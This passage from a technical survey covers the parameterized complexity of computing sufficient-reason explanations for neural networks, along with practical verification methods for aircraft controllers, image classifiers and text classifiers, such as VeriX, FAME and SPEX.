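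The proof for a single hidden layer starts from the multicoloured clique problem. Given a graph whose points have p colours, the problem is to find p points, one of each colour, that are all directly connected to each other. The problem is W[1]-hard in p. Froese and colleagues turn the graph into a network with one real-valued input per colour, whose value selects a point of that colour.

They first give each point a whole-number label, chosen so that no two pairs of labels have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13 have this property, for instance. Each label w then gets a narrow spike, built from three neurons:

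max(0, 8(x − w) + 1) − max(0, 16(x − w)) + max(0, 8(x − w) − 1)

This expression is 1 at x = w and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8. For each colour, the network adds up the spikes for all points of that colour, so the total is positive only if the input is close to one of their labels. For each pair of colours, it adds similar spikes that depend on the sum of the two inputs, one for each line between points of those colours. Because all sums of labels differ, a spike at the sum of two labels corresponds to a single line.

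Suppose the red points have labels 1 and 2, the green points 4 and 8, and the only blue point 13. If the points 1, 4 and 13 all have lines to each other, the input (1, 4, 13) reaches three spikes for points and three for lines, for a total of 6. If the line between 1 and 13 is missing, the total is 5. The network subtracts 5, so its output is positive exactly when all six spikes contribute. The spikes are too narrow for an input between labels to make the output positive. With p colours, the network subtracts p + p(p − 1)/2 − 1 and has a positive output exactly when the graph has a clique with one point of each colour.

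For deeper networks, the proof uses the extra layers to simulate logical formulas with more levels of ANDs and ORs. If the number of layers is unlimited, positivity is NP-hard even with a single input.

These results carry over to explanations. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when f is positive and 0 otherwise, and we want to explain an output of 0. The empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when f is never positive. In the clique network, every spike is 0 when all inputs are 0, so the classifier outputs 0 on that instance. If the empty set is sufficient, it is the only minimum sufficient reason and the only subset-minimal one, so an algorithm that finds either kind for this instance also determines whether the graph has a clique. Since the number of inputs equals the number of colours, an FPT algorithm for either kind would give one for multicoloured clique.

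Real controllers have limited input ranges, but Froese and colleagues show that the problem remains hard when every input lies between 0 and some bound M. For the clique network, M can be the cube of the number of points in the graph. Rescaling the inputs to lie between 0 and 1 only makes the spikes narrower.

Froese and colleagues also concluded that going through the regions is essentially optimal, assuming the exponential time hypothesis. Their paper is dated September 2026, a month before OpenAI refuted that hypothesis, so the conclusion no longer follows. But their reduction still shows that an algorithm that decided positivity with an exponent growing much more slowly than the number of inputs could be used to find cliques far faster than any known method.

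### Other problems with few inputs

Some questions about neural networks are FPT in the number of inputs, n. One is injectivity, or whether a network always gives different outputs for different inputs. For networks with one hidden layer, an earlier algorithm by some of the same researchers decides this in time (n + 1)ⁿ multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the network. For n = 5, the first factor is 7,776, regardless of the number of neurons.

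This advantage disappears with a second hidden layer. Froese and colleagues take a network f and add one more input, t, and one more layer. The new network outputs the original inputs unchanged, together with

t − 2 max(0, t) + 2 max(0, t − f(x)).

If f(x) is positive for some x, this expression has the same value at t = f(x) and t = −f(x), so the new network isn't injective. If f(x) is never positive, the expression increases with t, and the new network is injective. So deciding injectivity is as hard as deciding positivity.

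Having few inputs also seems to be of limited help in training. In *Tractability via Low Dimensionality*, Ganian, Sommer and Sorge (2026) studied the training of networks whose weights and data are limited to finitely many whole-number values. The problem is hard even when those values are binary. Ganian et al. found FPT algorithms when the parameter combines the number of inputs with the width of the network and either the number of outputs or the allowed error. A small n limits how many different input vectors exist, but training also has to search through the possible weights.

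### Rounding the inputs

We can make the table finite again by rounding each input to one of q levels before passing it to the network. There are then at most qⁿ different input vectors, and the problem is FPT in n for fixed q, as it was for the loan classifier.

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, rounded the inputs to networks like those of ACAS Xu so that they could evaluate every possible input. The original training data were not public, so they trained their own networks using a similar open-source system. They rounded the distance to 32 levels, the two angles to 41 each and the two speeds to 4 each, which gives 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 possible inputs. Evaluating a network with seven hidden layers of 100 neurons on all of them took 0.87 seconds on one processor core. The resulting table is enough to check any safety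 property of the rounded network. The verifier ReluVal took 171 seconds to check a single property of the same network without rounding.

The table also makes it easy to find minimum sufficient reasons. As with the anchors for loan applicants, a set of held inputs is sufficient exactly when every row with a different advisory differs from the instance on at least one input in the set. One pass through the 860,672 rows therefore shows which of the 32 sets are sufficient.

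Rounding can also make the explanations more useful. A sufficient reason without rounding holds each input at its exact value, such as a distance of 4,812.7 feet, which may never occur again. Rounding extends the same explanation to every distance that rounds to the same level.

Jia and Rinard can also run the check on the same software the aircraft would use. This helps because verifiers often reason about exact real numbers, while networks run with limited precision, so their results can differ when scores are nearly tied. Ladner and colleagues had to tighten the competition's rules in 2026 for this reason. Under the old rules, one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample that slightly violated the input limits.

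The guarantee holds only if the aircraft also rounds its inputs in flight. If it runs the original network, the table does not cover inputs between the levels. In the clique network, for example, rounding every input to a number halfway between two whole numbers would miss all the spikes for points, so the output would never be positive, even if the graph had a clique. A finer grid would find the spikes, but the labels can be as large as the cube of the number of points, so q would have to grow with the graph. The table's size would then again be a large number raised to the power n.

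Rounding also changes the controller's behaviour between the lookup table's entries. There, the controller uses the advice for the nearest entry, so a tiny change in a sensor reading can cause a sudden change in the scores. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable because using the nearest entry was effective at avoiding collisions in earlier simulations. Rounding leaves the entries themselves unchanged, so Jia and Rinard's larger network still agrees with the original table on 98.5% of them.

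A correct explanation of one advisory doesn't show that the advice is safe to follow, because a collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) checks whether the advisories are safe to follow by rounding the state of the two aircraft and working backwards from unsafe states. It found the early prototype unsafe.

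## Image classifiers described by pixels and by blocks of pixels

Researchers often test small image classifiers on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, which are 28 by 28 pixels. If each pixel is a feature, then n = 784 and there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible sets of pixels, or about 10²³⁶. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for larger classifiers, has n = 50,176, and the number of possible sets has more than 15,000 digits.

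Finding a minimum sufficient reason is still FPT in n, because a grey pixel has only 256 possible values, so q is fixed. But the result has no practical use here, because the running time is exponential in n and n = 784. Even an algorithm that took only 1.1ⁿ steps would need about 10³² steps for a digit, which would take far longer than the age of the universe at a billion steps a second.

A useful parameter is also small compared with N, but n is about a tenth of the number of weights in one of the digit classifiers discussed below. That classifier has 8,040 weights, and 7,840 of them connect the pixels to the first hidden layer. Most verifiers also treat pixel values as real numbers, and the problem is then probably not FPT, as with the aircraft controller.

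### Freeing one pixel at a time

Researchers who want provable explanations of image classifiers therefore settle for weaker ones, as Huang and Marques-Silva did for the aircraft controller. They accept a subset-minimal reason, find it by testing pixels one at a time, and let the pixels outside it vary only slightly. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) describes an early system that did all of this.

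VeriX makes a single pass over the features and uses a neural network verifier for each sufficiency check. An image of a digit takes 784 queries, one per pixel, instead of one for each of the 2⁷⁸⁴ sets of pixels.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the pass with an input of nine pixels. The verifier confirms that the label stays the same when pixel 1 varies, then when pixels 1 and 2 vary together, and then when pixels 1 to 3 do. When pixel 4 varies too, the verifier finds an input that gets a different label, so the pass keeps pixel 4. The same happens when pixel 5 varies with pixels 1 to 3, so the pass keeps pixel 5 as well. It then frees pixels 6, 7 and 9 and keeps pixel 8, which gives the explanation {4, 5, 8}.

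Each failed query produces an altered image with a different label. A person who wonders why a pixel is in the explanation can look at that image, which VeriX provides without extra computation.

The result of the pass depends on the order of the pixels, so VeriX starts with those to which the network is least sensitive, because it can probably free them. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) reports that explanations for an MNIST network averaged 153 pixels with this order and 231 when the pass went from the first pixel to the last.

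Even the better order may give an explanation much longer than the shortest. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an explanation at most n^0.49 times as long as the shortest. For n = 784, this factor is about 26.

For a particular image, it is sometimes possible to show that the reason found is close to the shortest. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) uses the fact that if changing a single pixel can change the decision, every sufficient reason must contain that pixel. If changing two pixels together can change the decision but changing either alone cannot, every sufficient reason must contain at least one of them. Drawing a line between the pixels of each such pair gives a graph, and every sufficient reason must include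 a vertex cover of it, meaning a set of pixels that contains at least one end of every line. Any sufficient reason is therefore at least as long as the number of necessary single pixels plus the size of the smallest vertex cover. If the reason found has 7 pixels and this lower bound is 5, the reason is at most 1.4 times as long as the shortest.

Testing every pair in a digit can take up to 306,936 queries. Each query is fairly easy, though, because only two pixels vary.

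### How far the freed pixels may vary

VeriX guarantees the decision only while every freed pixel stays within a small distance ε of its original value. This restriction usually makes the explanation shorter. Bassan and colleagues used ε = 0.01 for digits and traffic signs. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, as is usual, neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary image file are about 0.004 apart, so a freed pixel can move by only two levels in either direction, which nobody would see. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, they used 0.001 because the network was not very robust. This is less than one level on the same scale, so the guarantee covers no image file other than the original.

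Such an explanation therefore doesn't show that the background is irrelevant in the everyday sense, because the label might well change if someone painted the freed pixels white.

The choice of ε also has a large effect on the length of the explanation. Bassan and colleagues varied it for their MNIST network:

| Distance ε | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
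| Pixels in the explanation | 59 | 88 | 119 | 153 | 187 | 219 |

These are averages, and the lengths varied widely from image to image. When an explanation is empty, Wu and colleagues recommend a larger ε. With a large enough ε, the explanation may include the whole image.

Letting the freed pixels take any value has a drawback besides the length of the explanations. Most of the completions look like a piece of the original image surrounded by noise. Bassan, Eliav and Gur point out that such images are unlike the network's training data, so its decisions on them may be a poor guide to which pixels matter. The impossible loan applications raised a similar problem, but here nobody can list the impossible photographs and exclude them.

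One alternative is to replace all freed pixels with a fixed baseline, such as black. Checking whether a set is sufficient then takes one evaluation of the network, but the result depends on the baseline. Bassan, Eliav and Gur proved that finding the smallest sufficient set is still NP-complete, as there are 2ⁿ sets to choose from. They instead train the network to output a set of pixels along with each decision. During training, a second evaluation with the other pixels altered tests whether the decision stays the same, and a penalty keeps the set small. This is much faster than searching for a reason afterwards, but it doesn't prove that the set is sufficient.

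### Faster checks and larger batches

VeriX took 8,815 seconds, or nearly two and a half hours, to produce one explanation for a network that helps keep an aircraft on the taxiway. Bassan and colleagues later needed 36 seconds for a network of the same design, though they also used a different verifier.

Before checking the network, the method shrinks it by merging neurons that behave similarly. It replaces their exact outputs with ranges wide enough to cover the error this introduces, so the shrunken network gives each class a range of possible scores. If the lowest possible score of the chosen class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the pixels held fixed are sufficient for the original network too.

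If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive. In a toy example with three inputs, holding the third input fixed gives the chosen class a score between 17 and 59 and its rival one between 4 and 28. After the method splits one neuron from the merged group, the ranges become 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which proves that the third input is sufficient. In general, the method starts with 10% of the neurons and adds another 10% whenever a check is inconclusive. If it finds an input that changes the original network's decision, it keeps the pixel and moves on.

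Bassan and colleagues tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. Their networks have roughly 400,000, 4 million and 600,000 weights respectively. The table compares their method with the plain pass on the full network. The pixel counts are from runs with time limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds.

| Dataset | Pixels per image | Pixels kept, full network | Pixels kept, shrunken network | Average time, full network | Average time, shrunken network |
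|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 409 | 204 | 3.5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 449 | 308 | 31 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GTSRB | 1,024 | 502 | 231 | 6.5 hours | 2.8 hours |

Without a time limit, both methods produce the same explanation. The plain pass kept more pixels here because it had tested fewer of them when it reached the time limit.

Another way to save time is to free many pixels at once. VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, splits the remaining pixels in half and tests a whole half with a single query. Testing pixels separately and then freeing all that pass is not safe. For example, with the classifier f = a AND (b OR c) at (1,1,1), one can free b or c, but not both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to choose which pixels to free together without fixing an order in advance.

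FAME computes how much each freed pixel can help each rival class at most. Suppose rival A needs to gain more than 10 points to overtake the chosen class, and rival B more than 20. Three pixels can help the rivals by at most the following amounts:

| Pixel | Points for A | Points for B | Largest share of either margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

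FAME starts with pixel 3, which uses up the smallest share of either margin. It can then add pixel 1, for totals of 5 and 11 points. Adding pixel 2 would bring A's total to 12, over the limit, so pixel 2 stays fixed for now. Freeing pixels 1 and 3 together is safe because the calculation covers all combined changes to them. FAME then recomputes the amounts and looks for another batch.

The amounts are upper bounds, so FAME may keep pixels unnecessarily. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore run VeriX+ afterwards to get a subset-minimal reason. They compared this combination with VeriX+ alone on four small networks, using only images whose label can change within the allowed distance (0.05 for digits and 0.01 for signs).

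| Network | Features kept, VeriX+ | Features kept, FAME and VeriX+ | Seconds, VeriX+ | Seconds, FAME and VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 224 | 14 | 14 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 114 | 57 | 34 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 | 333 | 56 | 9 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 322 | 185 | 138 |

The fully connected networks have only 20 hidden neurons each. On one of them, the new explanations are slightly longer than the old ones, because two subset-minimal reasons for the same decision can differ in length.

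Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a deeper CIFAR-10 network, on which VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. FAME alone freed an average of 241 of the 1,024 pixels, leaving about three quarters of the image in the explanation. The search for batches took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU. An intermediate stage reportedly freed 476 pixels on average, which is puzzling because the final stage should only free more. The two averages may cover different images. This network has only a little over 100,000 weights, while widely used photo classifiers have many millions.

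### What people can do with hundreds of pixels

An explanation made up of 200 pixels has far more features than people can keep in mind. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) cites psychological research that puts the limit at four or five interacting variables. It adds that the number of values matters too, because k features with q values each have qᵏ combinations. Five yes-or-no features have 32 combinations, while five greyscale pixels have about 10¹². *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) takes a limit of nine features from George Miller's 1956 paper, which was about short-term memory and perception rather than explanations of classifiers.

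These limits apply to lists, and people don't read highlighted pixels as a list. They may see 200 pixels as a single shape, such as the outline of an arrow, but then they remember the shape rather than the exact set of pixels, and the proof holds only for the exact set.

Sufficient reasons are long partly because they must guarantee the decision. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a classifier with 1,000 yes-or-no features that adds up the weights of the features equal to 1 and checks whether the total reaches 1,250. One feature has weight 1,000 and the rest have weight 1. If every feature is 1, a sufficient reason needs the heavy feature and 250 others. But if only the heavy feature is fixed and the others are random, the decision stays the same with a probability of at least 0.999999. For images, this approach again has the problem that random pixels don't make a realistic picture.

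The highlighted pixels can at least show whether a classifier uses the right part of the image. The GTSRB dataset marks the region of each image that contains the traffic sign. Bassan and colleagues found that 93.33% of the features in their provable explanations fell inside this region, compared with 60.36% for Anchors, an older method that estimates sufficiency by sampling altered images. The images are cropped closely around the sign, so random pixels would probably fall inside the region about half the time. On that estimate, Anchors did little better than chance, while the provable explanations did much better.

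Surprisingly, the red ring around a sign was among the first parts the method could free in one example, and the edges of an arrow were enough without its interior in another.

Anchors is much faster, taking about a second or less per image, but only 25% of its explanations for MNIST, 17% for GTSRB and 3% for CIFAR-10 were sufficient within the allowed distance.

### Grouping pixels into blocks

The simplest way to reduce the number of features is to group neighbouring pixels and either fix all the pixels in a group or let them all vary. Bassan and colleagues similarly treat the red, green and blue values of a pixel as one feature, so their colour images have n = 1,024 instead of 3,072.

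Dividing an MNIST image into blocks of 7 by 7 pixels gives 16 blocks, which have only 65,536 subsets. Queries on the MNIST network of Bassan and colleagues took about a quarter of a second on average when the network had 90% of its neurons. At that rate, a computer could check every set of blocks in about four and a half hours and find a sufficient set of the smallest possible size. Some queries would take longer than average, but many would be unnecessary, because adding blocks to a sufficient set always gives another sufficient set.

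The individual checks don't become easier, though. The pixels in a freed block still vary independently, so a block of 49 grey pixels is a single feature with 256⁴⁹ values, or about 10¹¹⁸. Grouping reduces n from 784 to 16 but raises q from 256 to 256⁴⁹, so the number of possible images stays the same. The table method from the loan classifier remains infeasible, and the search still needs a verifier.

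Bassan and Katz call such blocks of pixels bundles and propose them because people may find high-level explanations easier to understand. They report that bundles made explanations of digit and clothing classifiers significantly easier to interpret and helped the method scale. The guarantee still holds because the pixels in a sufficient set of blocks also form a sufficient set.

A minimum reason in blocks never has more items than a minimum reason in pixels, because the blocks that contain a sufficient set of pixels are also sufficient. But it often covers more of the image, because it must include a whole block even if only one pixel in that block is necessary.

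For the same classifier and decision, the explanation also depends on where the block boundaries are. Take an image of four black or white pixels, with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, and the classifier g = a AND (b OR (c AND d)) from the first section. At (1,1,1,1), the minimum reason in pixels is {a, b}. If the blocks are the two rows, the top row is sufficient, so the explanation covers half the image. If the blocks are the two columns, neither is sufficient, so the explanation is the whole image. With a and c fixed at 1, g is 0 when b and d are 0, and with b and d fixed at 1, g is 0 when a is 0.

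Superpixels are blocks that follow the contents of the image, for example by grouping neighbouring pixels of similar brightness. They avoid cutting an object in half arbitrarily, but a separate program draws the boundaries without using any information about how the classifier works. Wu and colleagues show a handwritten "2" divided into three segments. Anchors would pick the two that make up the visible digit, and most people would probably do the same.

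The explanation from VeriX also includes some of the black background, because the digit might be a "0" or a "3" if certain pixels on the left or in the middle were white. If explanations can only be built from the three segments, a sufficient reason that needs even one background pixel has to include the entire background, which makes it the whole image again.

### A digit classifier with sixteen blocks

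Describing images by blocks makes the checks easier if the classifier receives only a coarse value for each block. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, trained a decision tree of this kind on a dataset of 8-by-8-pixel handwritten digits. Simas divided each image into sixteen 2-by-2 blocks, added up the brightness in each block and rounded the total to one of four levels. Here n = 16 and q = 4, so there are 4¹⁶ possible inputs, or about 4.3 billion. A computer that evaluates a million inputs a second could go through them all in about 72 minutes, so the FPT result is useful again.

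Simas wanted to find the smallest set of blocks whose values determine the tree's prediction for every input, rather than for a single one. One can delete the other blocks from the input and still recover every prediction.

For 510 distinct inputs from outside the training data, the smallest set of blocks that distinguishes all inputs with different predictions has eleven blocks. Simas compared every pair of inputs with different predictions. For each pair, the set must contain at least one block on which the two inputs differ, as with the anchors for loan applicants. Nineteen requirements remained after Simas removed the redundant ones, and a search through all 65,536 sets of blocks found five sets of eleven that meet them.

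Across all 4¹⁶ inputs, fifteen of the sixteen blocks are needed to determine the tree's prediction, all but the one in the bottom-left corner. When every combination of values is allowed, a block is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the prediction, so there is only one smallest set. Simas found it by comparing the 7,260 pairs of the tree's 121 leaves instead of evaluating every input. Each leaf corresponds to a range of values for each block. If two leaves have different predictions and their ranges overlap on every block but one, that block is necessary.

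The four additional blocks are necessary because of inputs outside the 510 examples. For the top-left block, Simas shows two inputs that differ only in that block and get different predictions. Some of the 4.3 billion inputs don't look like handwriting, so eleven blocks might be enough for every digit that a person would write. Proving that would require a precise description of plausible handwriting.

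The tree as a whole depends on fifteen blocks, but every single decision has a sufficient reason with at most ten, because the tree makes at most ten tests before it reaches a leaf and fixing the tested blocks guarantees the same leaf. Ten is still more than the four or five items that people can supposedly handle, but many decisions may have shorter reasons.

The coarse input probably reduces accuracy somewhat. The tree classifies 76.7% of the held-out images correctly, while common methods that use all 64 pixels get well over 90% on this dataset. Part of the difference comes from using a single decision tree.

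### Location without content

An explanation made of blocks shows where the important part of an image is, but not what matters about it. If the explanation for a traffic sign consists of three blocks near the centre, the deciding property might be a colour, an edge or the shape of a numeral. Smaller blocks narrow down the location and may reveal a shape, as with the arrow's edges, but they make the explanation longer.

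The sixteen-block classifier gives slightly more information, because each block has a meaningful value. An explanation might mention that the top-right block contains a lot of ink, but it can't give the direction of the stroke, because the classifier receives only the total ink in each block. For a classifier that uses the pixels themselves, it can help to show an altered image that gets a different label. If a few white pixels on the left turn a "2" into a "0", a person can guess that the gap on the left was important. But the person has to supply the concept of a gap, because neither classifier has it as an input feature.

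## Text classifiers described by tokens

A word such as "terrible" means something to a reader by itself, so an explanation made of words can be more informative than one made of pixels. Text classifiers and language models split a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, typically of around 100,000. If each position in the text is a feature and the token there is its value, a 20-token film review has n = 20 features, each with q ≈ 100,000 possible values.

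The review has about a million sets of positions, as many as the loan application. But each position can hold any of 100,000 tokens, so there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of that length. At a million evaluations a second, checking a set of 19 fixed tokens takes a tenth of a second, because only one position varies. The check takes nearly three hours with 18 fixed tokens and 32 years with 17.

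A long prompt also has too many sets of token positions to enumerate. Google's Gemini 1.5 accepted prompts of a million tokens in 2024, and other leading models have since reached similar lengths. A million positions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ subsets, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

A different encoding doesn't remove the difficulty. Seventeen yes-or-no features can identify any of 100,000 tokens, but the review then has n = 340, and a table of decisions has 2³⁴⁰ rows, or about 10¹⁰². Another encoding uses one yes-or-no feature for each token in the list to record whether the text contains it. That makes n = 100,000 and loses the order of the words.

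### Why short texts can be hard

The FPT result for the loan classifier needed a bound on q. A short construction shows that without this bound, the problem is probably not FPT in n.

The construction again uses the multicoloured clique problem, this time on a graph whose points have n colours. The vocabulary has one token per point, plus a blank. The classifier takes texts of n tokens and outputs yes exactly when position 1 holds a point of the first colour, position 2 a point of the second colour and so on, and a line joins every two of these points. Checking the lines takes at most n(n − 1)/2 look-ups in the graph, so the classifier runs in polynomial time. The instance is a text of n blanks, for which the classifier outputs no.

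The empty set is a sufficient reason for this answer exactly when the classifier answers no for every possible text, which means that the graph has no clique with one point of each colour. As in the earlier proof, an algorithm that finds minimum or subset-minimal reasons would therefore solve the clique problem, which is W[1]-hard in the number of colours, here equal to n. Checking sufficiency is co-W[1]-hard in n, because the opposite question, whether some text changes the decision, is W[1]-hard.

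The aircraft controller needed narrow spikes so that a real number could identify a point of the graph. Here a token identifies the point directly. Ordyniak and colleagues also use cliques in several of their proofs, but they give every point its own yes-or-no feature. Their number of features, n, therefore grows with the graph, and those proofs establish hardness for other parameters.

This argument works only if the vocabulary grows with the graph. With a fixed list of 100,000 tokens, the problem is still formally FPT in n, but the running time contains the factor 100,000ⁿ, which is no better in practice.

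### Weaker kinds of sufficiency

Sentiment classifiers probably don't contain hidden clique problems, but a sufficient reason for one of their decisions has to include most of the review if the free positions can hold any token. Filling a few of those positions with words like "not" or "awful" can often reverse the decision. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) expected the explanation to be the entire text in most cases.

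Researchers therefore restrict what can happen to the tokens outside the explanation. The table compares the options for a 20-token review with a 5-token explanation.

| The other 15 tokens | Texts covered | What a successful check guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Any tokens | 10⁷⁵ | The decision is the same for every text with the 5 held tokens in place |
| A mask in every position | 1 | The decision is the same for this masked text |
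| One of 15 similar words in each position | about 4 × 10¹⁷ | The decision is the same for all these texts |
| Random replacements | as many as one samples | The decision probably changes only rarely |

A mask is a special token that stands for a missing word. Bassan and colleagues point out in their work on self-explaining networks that some developers already use it when they train language models, so it is arguably a more natural baseline than a black pixel. Deleting the tokens also leaves a single text to evaluate, but shifts the remaining words to new positions.

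Masking, like a black baseline for pixels, requires only one evaluation per set of tokens, however large the vocabulary is. Searching all sets of tokens in a 20-token review is therefore feasible. But the result doesn't cover texts in which other words replace the masks.

Adding a word can also undo masked sufficiency. A classifier might label "impress" on its own as positive, "fails to impress" as negative, and "never fails to impress" as positive again. The single pass over the features can therefore stop at a set that contains a much smaller sufficient one.

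Language researchers often use "sufficiency" for a score of how well a classifier does when it sees only the words a person marked as the reason for the label. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) tested whether words with good scores also help a classifier when added to its input as extra information. The results did not support this, so a good score is weak evidence that the marked words are useful.

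Anchors, the sampling method from the previous section, replaces the words outside the explanation with alternatives from a language model. It adds words to the explanation until the estimated share of unchanged decisions reaches a target. The altered texts are fairly realistic, an advantage over images with random pixels. However, *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) notes that Anchors does not guarantee a limit on the explanation's size, since fixing every word always meets the target.

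### Proofs for short reviews

La Malfa and colleagues computed minimum explanations that allow only similar words as replacements. Their networks represent each word by five numbers, called its embedding. For each word outside the explanation, they found the k words with the nearest embeddings and took the smallest box that contains them all. A verifier then checked whether the decision stays the same when the embeddings of the words outside the explanation take any values in their boxes.

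The guarantee covers every combination of the k neighbours. But training on sentiment labels tends to bring words with similar sentiment close together, so the neighbours of "good" may not include "bad". The boxes also contain points that correspond to no word. If the verifier finds a counterexample at one of these points, the explanation may include a word that isn't needed for any real text.

One of the two algorithms uses such counterexamples to narrow its search. For each counterexample, every sufficient reason must include at least one of the words it changes, as with the anchors for loan applicants. The algorithm proposes a smallest set of words that meets all the requirements found so far. If the verifier rejects the set, the new counterexample adds another requirement.

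La Malfa and colleagues tried this on 40 texts of 10 to 100 words from each of three collections of film reviews and tweets, using networks with at most 20,000 weights. In the version where the embeddings could move by at most ε, the faster algorithm took 8 seconds on average with ε = 0.01, three minutes with ε = 0.05 and 42 minutes with ε = 0.1.

The times varied widely between texts. For one five-word comment, the basic counterexample method had found nothing after two hours. Adding a search for counterexamples that change only a few words cut the time to 79 seconds, while the other algorithm took less than a second. For another text, the improved counterexample method was about six times faster than the other algorithm.

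Some explanations revealed clear mistakes. One network classified "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative, and the explanation included "not" and "dreadful". The network apparently failed to account for the negation. The researchers also looked for explanations without the names of actors and directors. When none existed, the decision depended on a name, which should not affect whether a review is positive.

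They also checked whether explanations from Anchors remained sufficient when the other words varied within their boxes:

| Network and texts | Average estimated precision | Explanations that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, film reviews | 99.6% | 12.5% |
| Fully connected, tweets | 97.5% | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, film reviews | 99.5% | 0% |
| Convolutional, tweets | 97.1% | 5.4% |

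Precision is the share of sampled replacements that leave the decision unchanged. An explanation can have 99% precision and still fail because of a single rare combination. Some failures may also come from points in the boxes that aren't words, so the table probably overstates how often explanations would fail on real texts.

Even a small language model with three billion weights is 150,000 times as large as the biggest of these networks.

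### Assuming that few combinations matter

Methods for explaining language models usually treat the model as a black box and measure how its output changes when they mask parts of the text. The output may be a sentiment score or the probability that the model gives its original answer to a question. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) showed how to do this for texts of a thousand words or more.

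Their method looks for interactions, which are groups of words whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" gets these sentiment scores:

| Words left in place | Score |
|---|---|
| both "never" and "fails" | +2 |
| only "never" | −2 |
| only "fails" | −2 |
| neither | +2 |

We can write any such table as a sum with one weight F(T) for each group of words T. If S is the set of words left in place, the formula is

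score(S) = sum over all groups T of (−1)^|S∩T| × F(T),

where |S∩T| is the number of words in T that are left in place. In the example, the group {never, fails} has weight 2 and all other groups have weight 0. A single weight thus reproduces all four scores. A method that gives each word its own weight would find nothing, because each word raises the score as often as it lowers it.

A text of n words has 2ⁿ weights. SPEX assumes that only a few are large and that these belong to small groups, usually of fewer than five words. It chooses the masks so that each measurement combines many weights. If only one of them is large, further masks reveal which words it belongs to, just as an error-correcting code locates errors in a message. The work then depends mainly on the number of large weights rather than the number of possible groups.

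SPEX needs 21,504 model calls for a 20-word text in its main setting, about 2% of the calls needed to try every mask. For a text of a thousand words it needs 43,008, which would take about 12 hours at one call a second, though the calls can run in parallel. For a text of 14 words or fewer, trying every mask takes fewer calls than SPEX.

Kang and colleagues tested the resulting formula on 10,000 new random masks per text. They measured its accuracy with R², which is 1 if the formula predicts every score exactly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average score. The table compares SPEX with the better of two methods that use a separate weight for each word or sentence.

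| Text | Model calls | R², SPEX | R², separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 16–31 words | 22,000 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Film reviews, 128–255 words | 31,000–35,000 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions about a passage, 512–1,023 words | 39,000–43,000 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Questions about several articles, 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

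The results for the longest reviews warrant some caution because the sentiment classifier, DistilBERT, normally processes at most 512 tokens. Most of the words in those reviews may therefore have had no effect, which would make the important interactions easier to find than in a model that processes the whole text.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, needed about a tenth as many calls for the same accuracy on film reviews and captioned images. They noticed that when a group of words has a large weight, its smaller subgroups usually do too. They therefore trained a collection of decision trees, which learn this kind of pattern well, to predict the model's output from the mask, and then computed the weights from the trees. About 200 weights were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy. The tests used texts of 256 to 512 words, or 64 to 128 sentences.

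This assumption does not hold in the "never fails" example. The pair has a large weight, but neither word has one alone, so no single split on either word improves a tree's predictions. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their method does poorly on interactions without important subgroups.

A newer method, ProxySHAP, also uses trees but computes the interactions from them much faster. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) report that its errors were lower than those of ProxySPEX across 54 datasets of several kinds, including text. They also ran it on inputs with more than 1,000 features. They computed exact interactions by trying every mask only for inputs of up to 25 features. For most larger inputs, they used models such as trees, whose exact interactions are easier to compute, so the results don't show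 how large the errors are for language models on long texts.

Some separate evidence suggests that few interactions matter. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compared a model's outputs on all masked versions of a prompt with predictions from only the largest 3% or 5% of interactions, and found very small errors. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found that most interactions are close to zero. But trying all masks is feasible only when a prompt has few units, so the evidence is weaker for prompts with thousands of words.

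### Influence is not sufficiency

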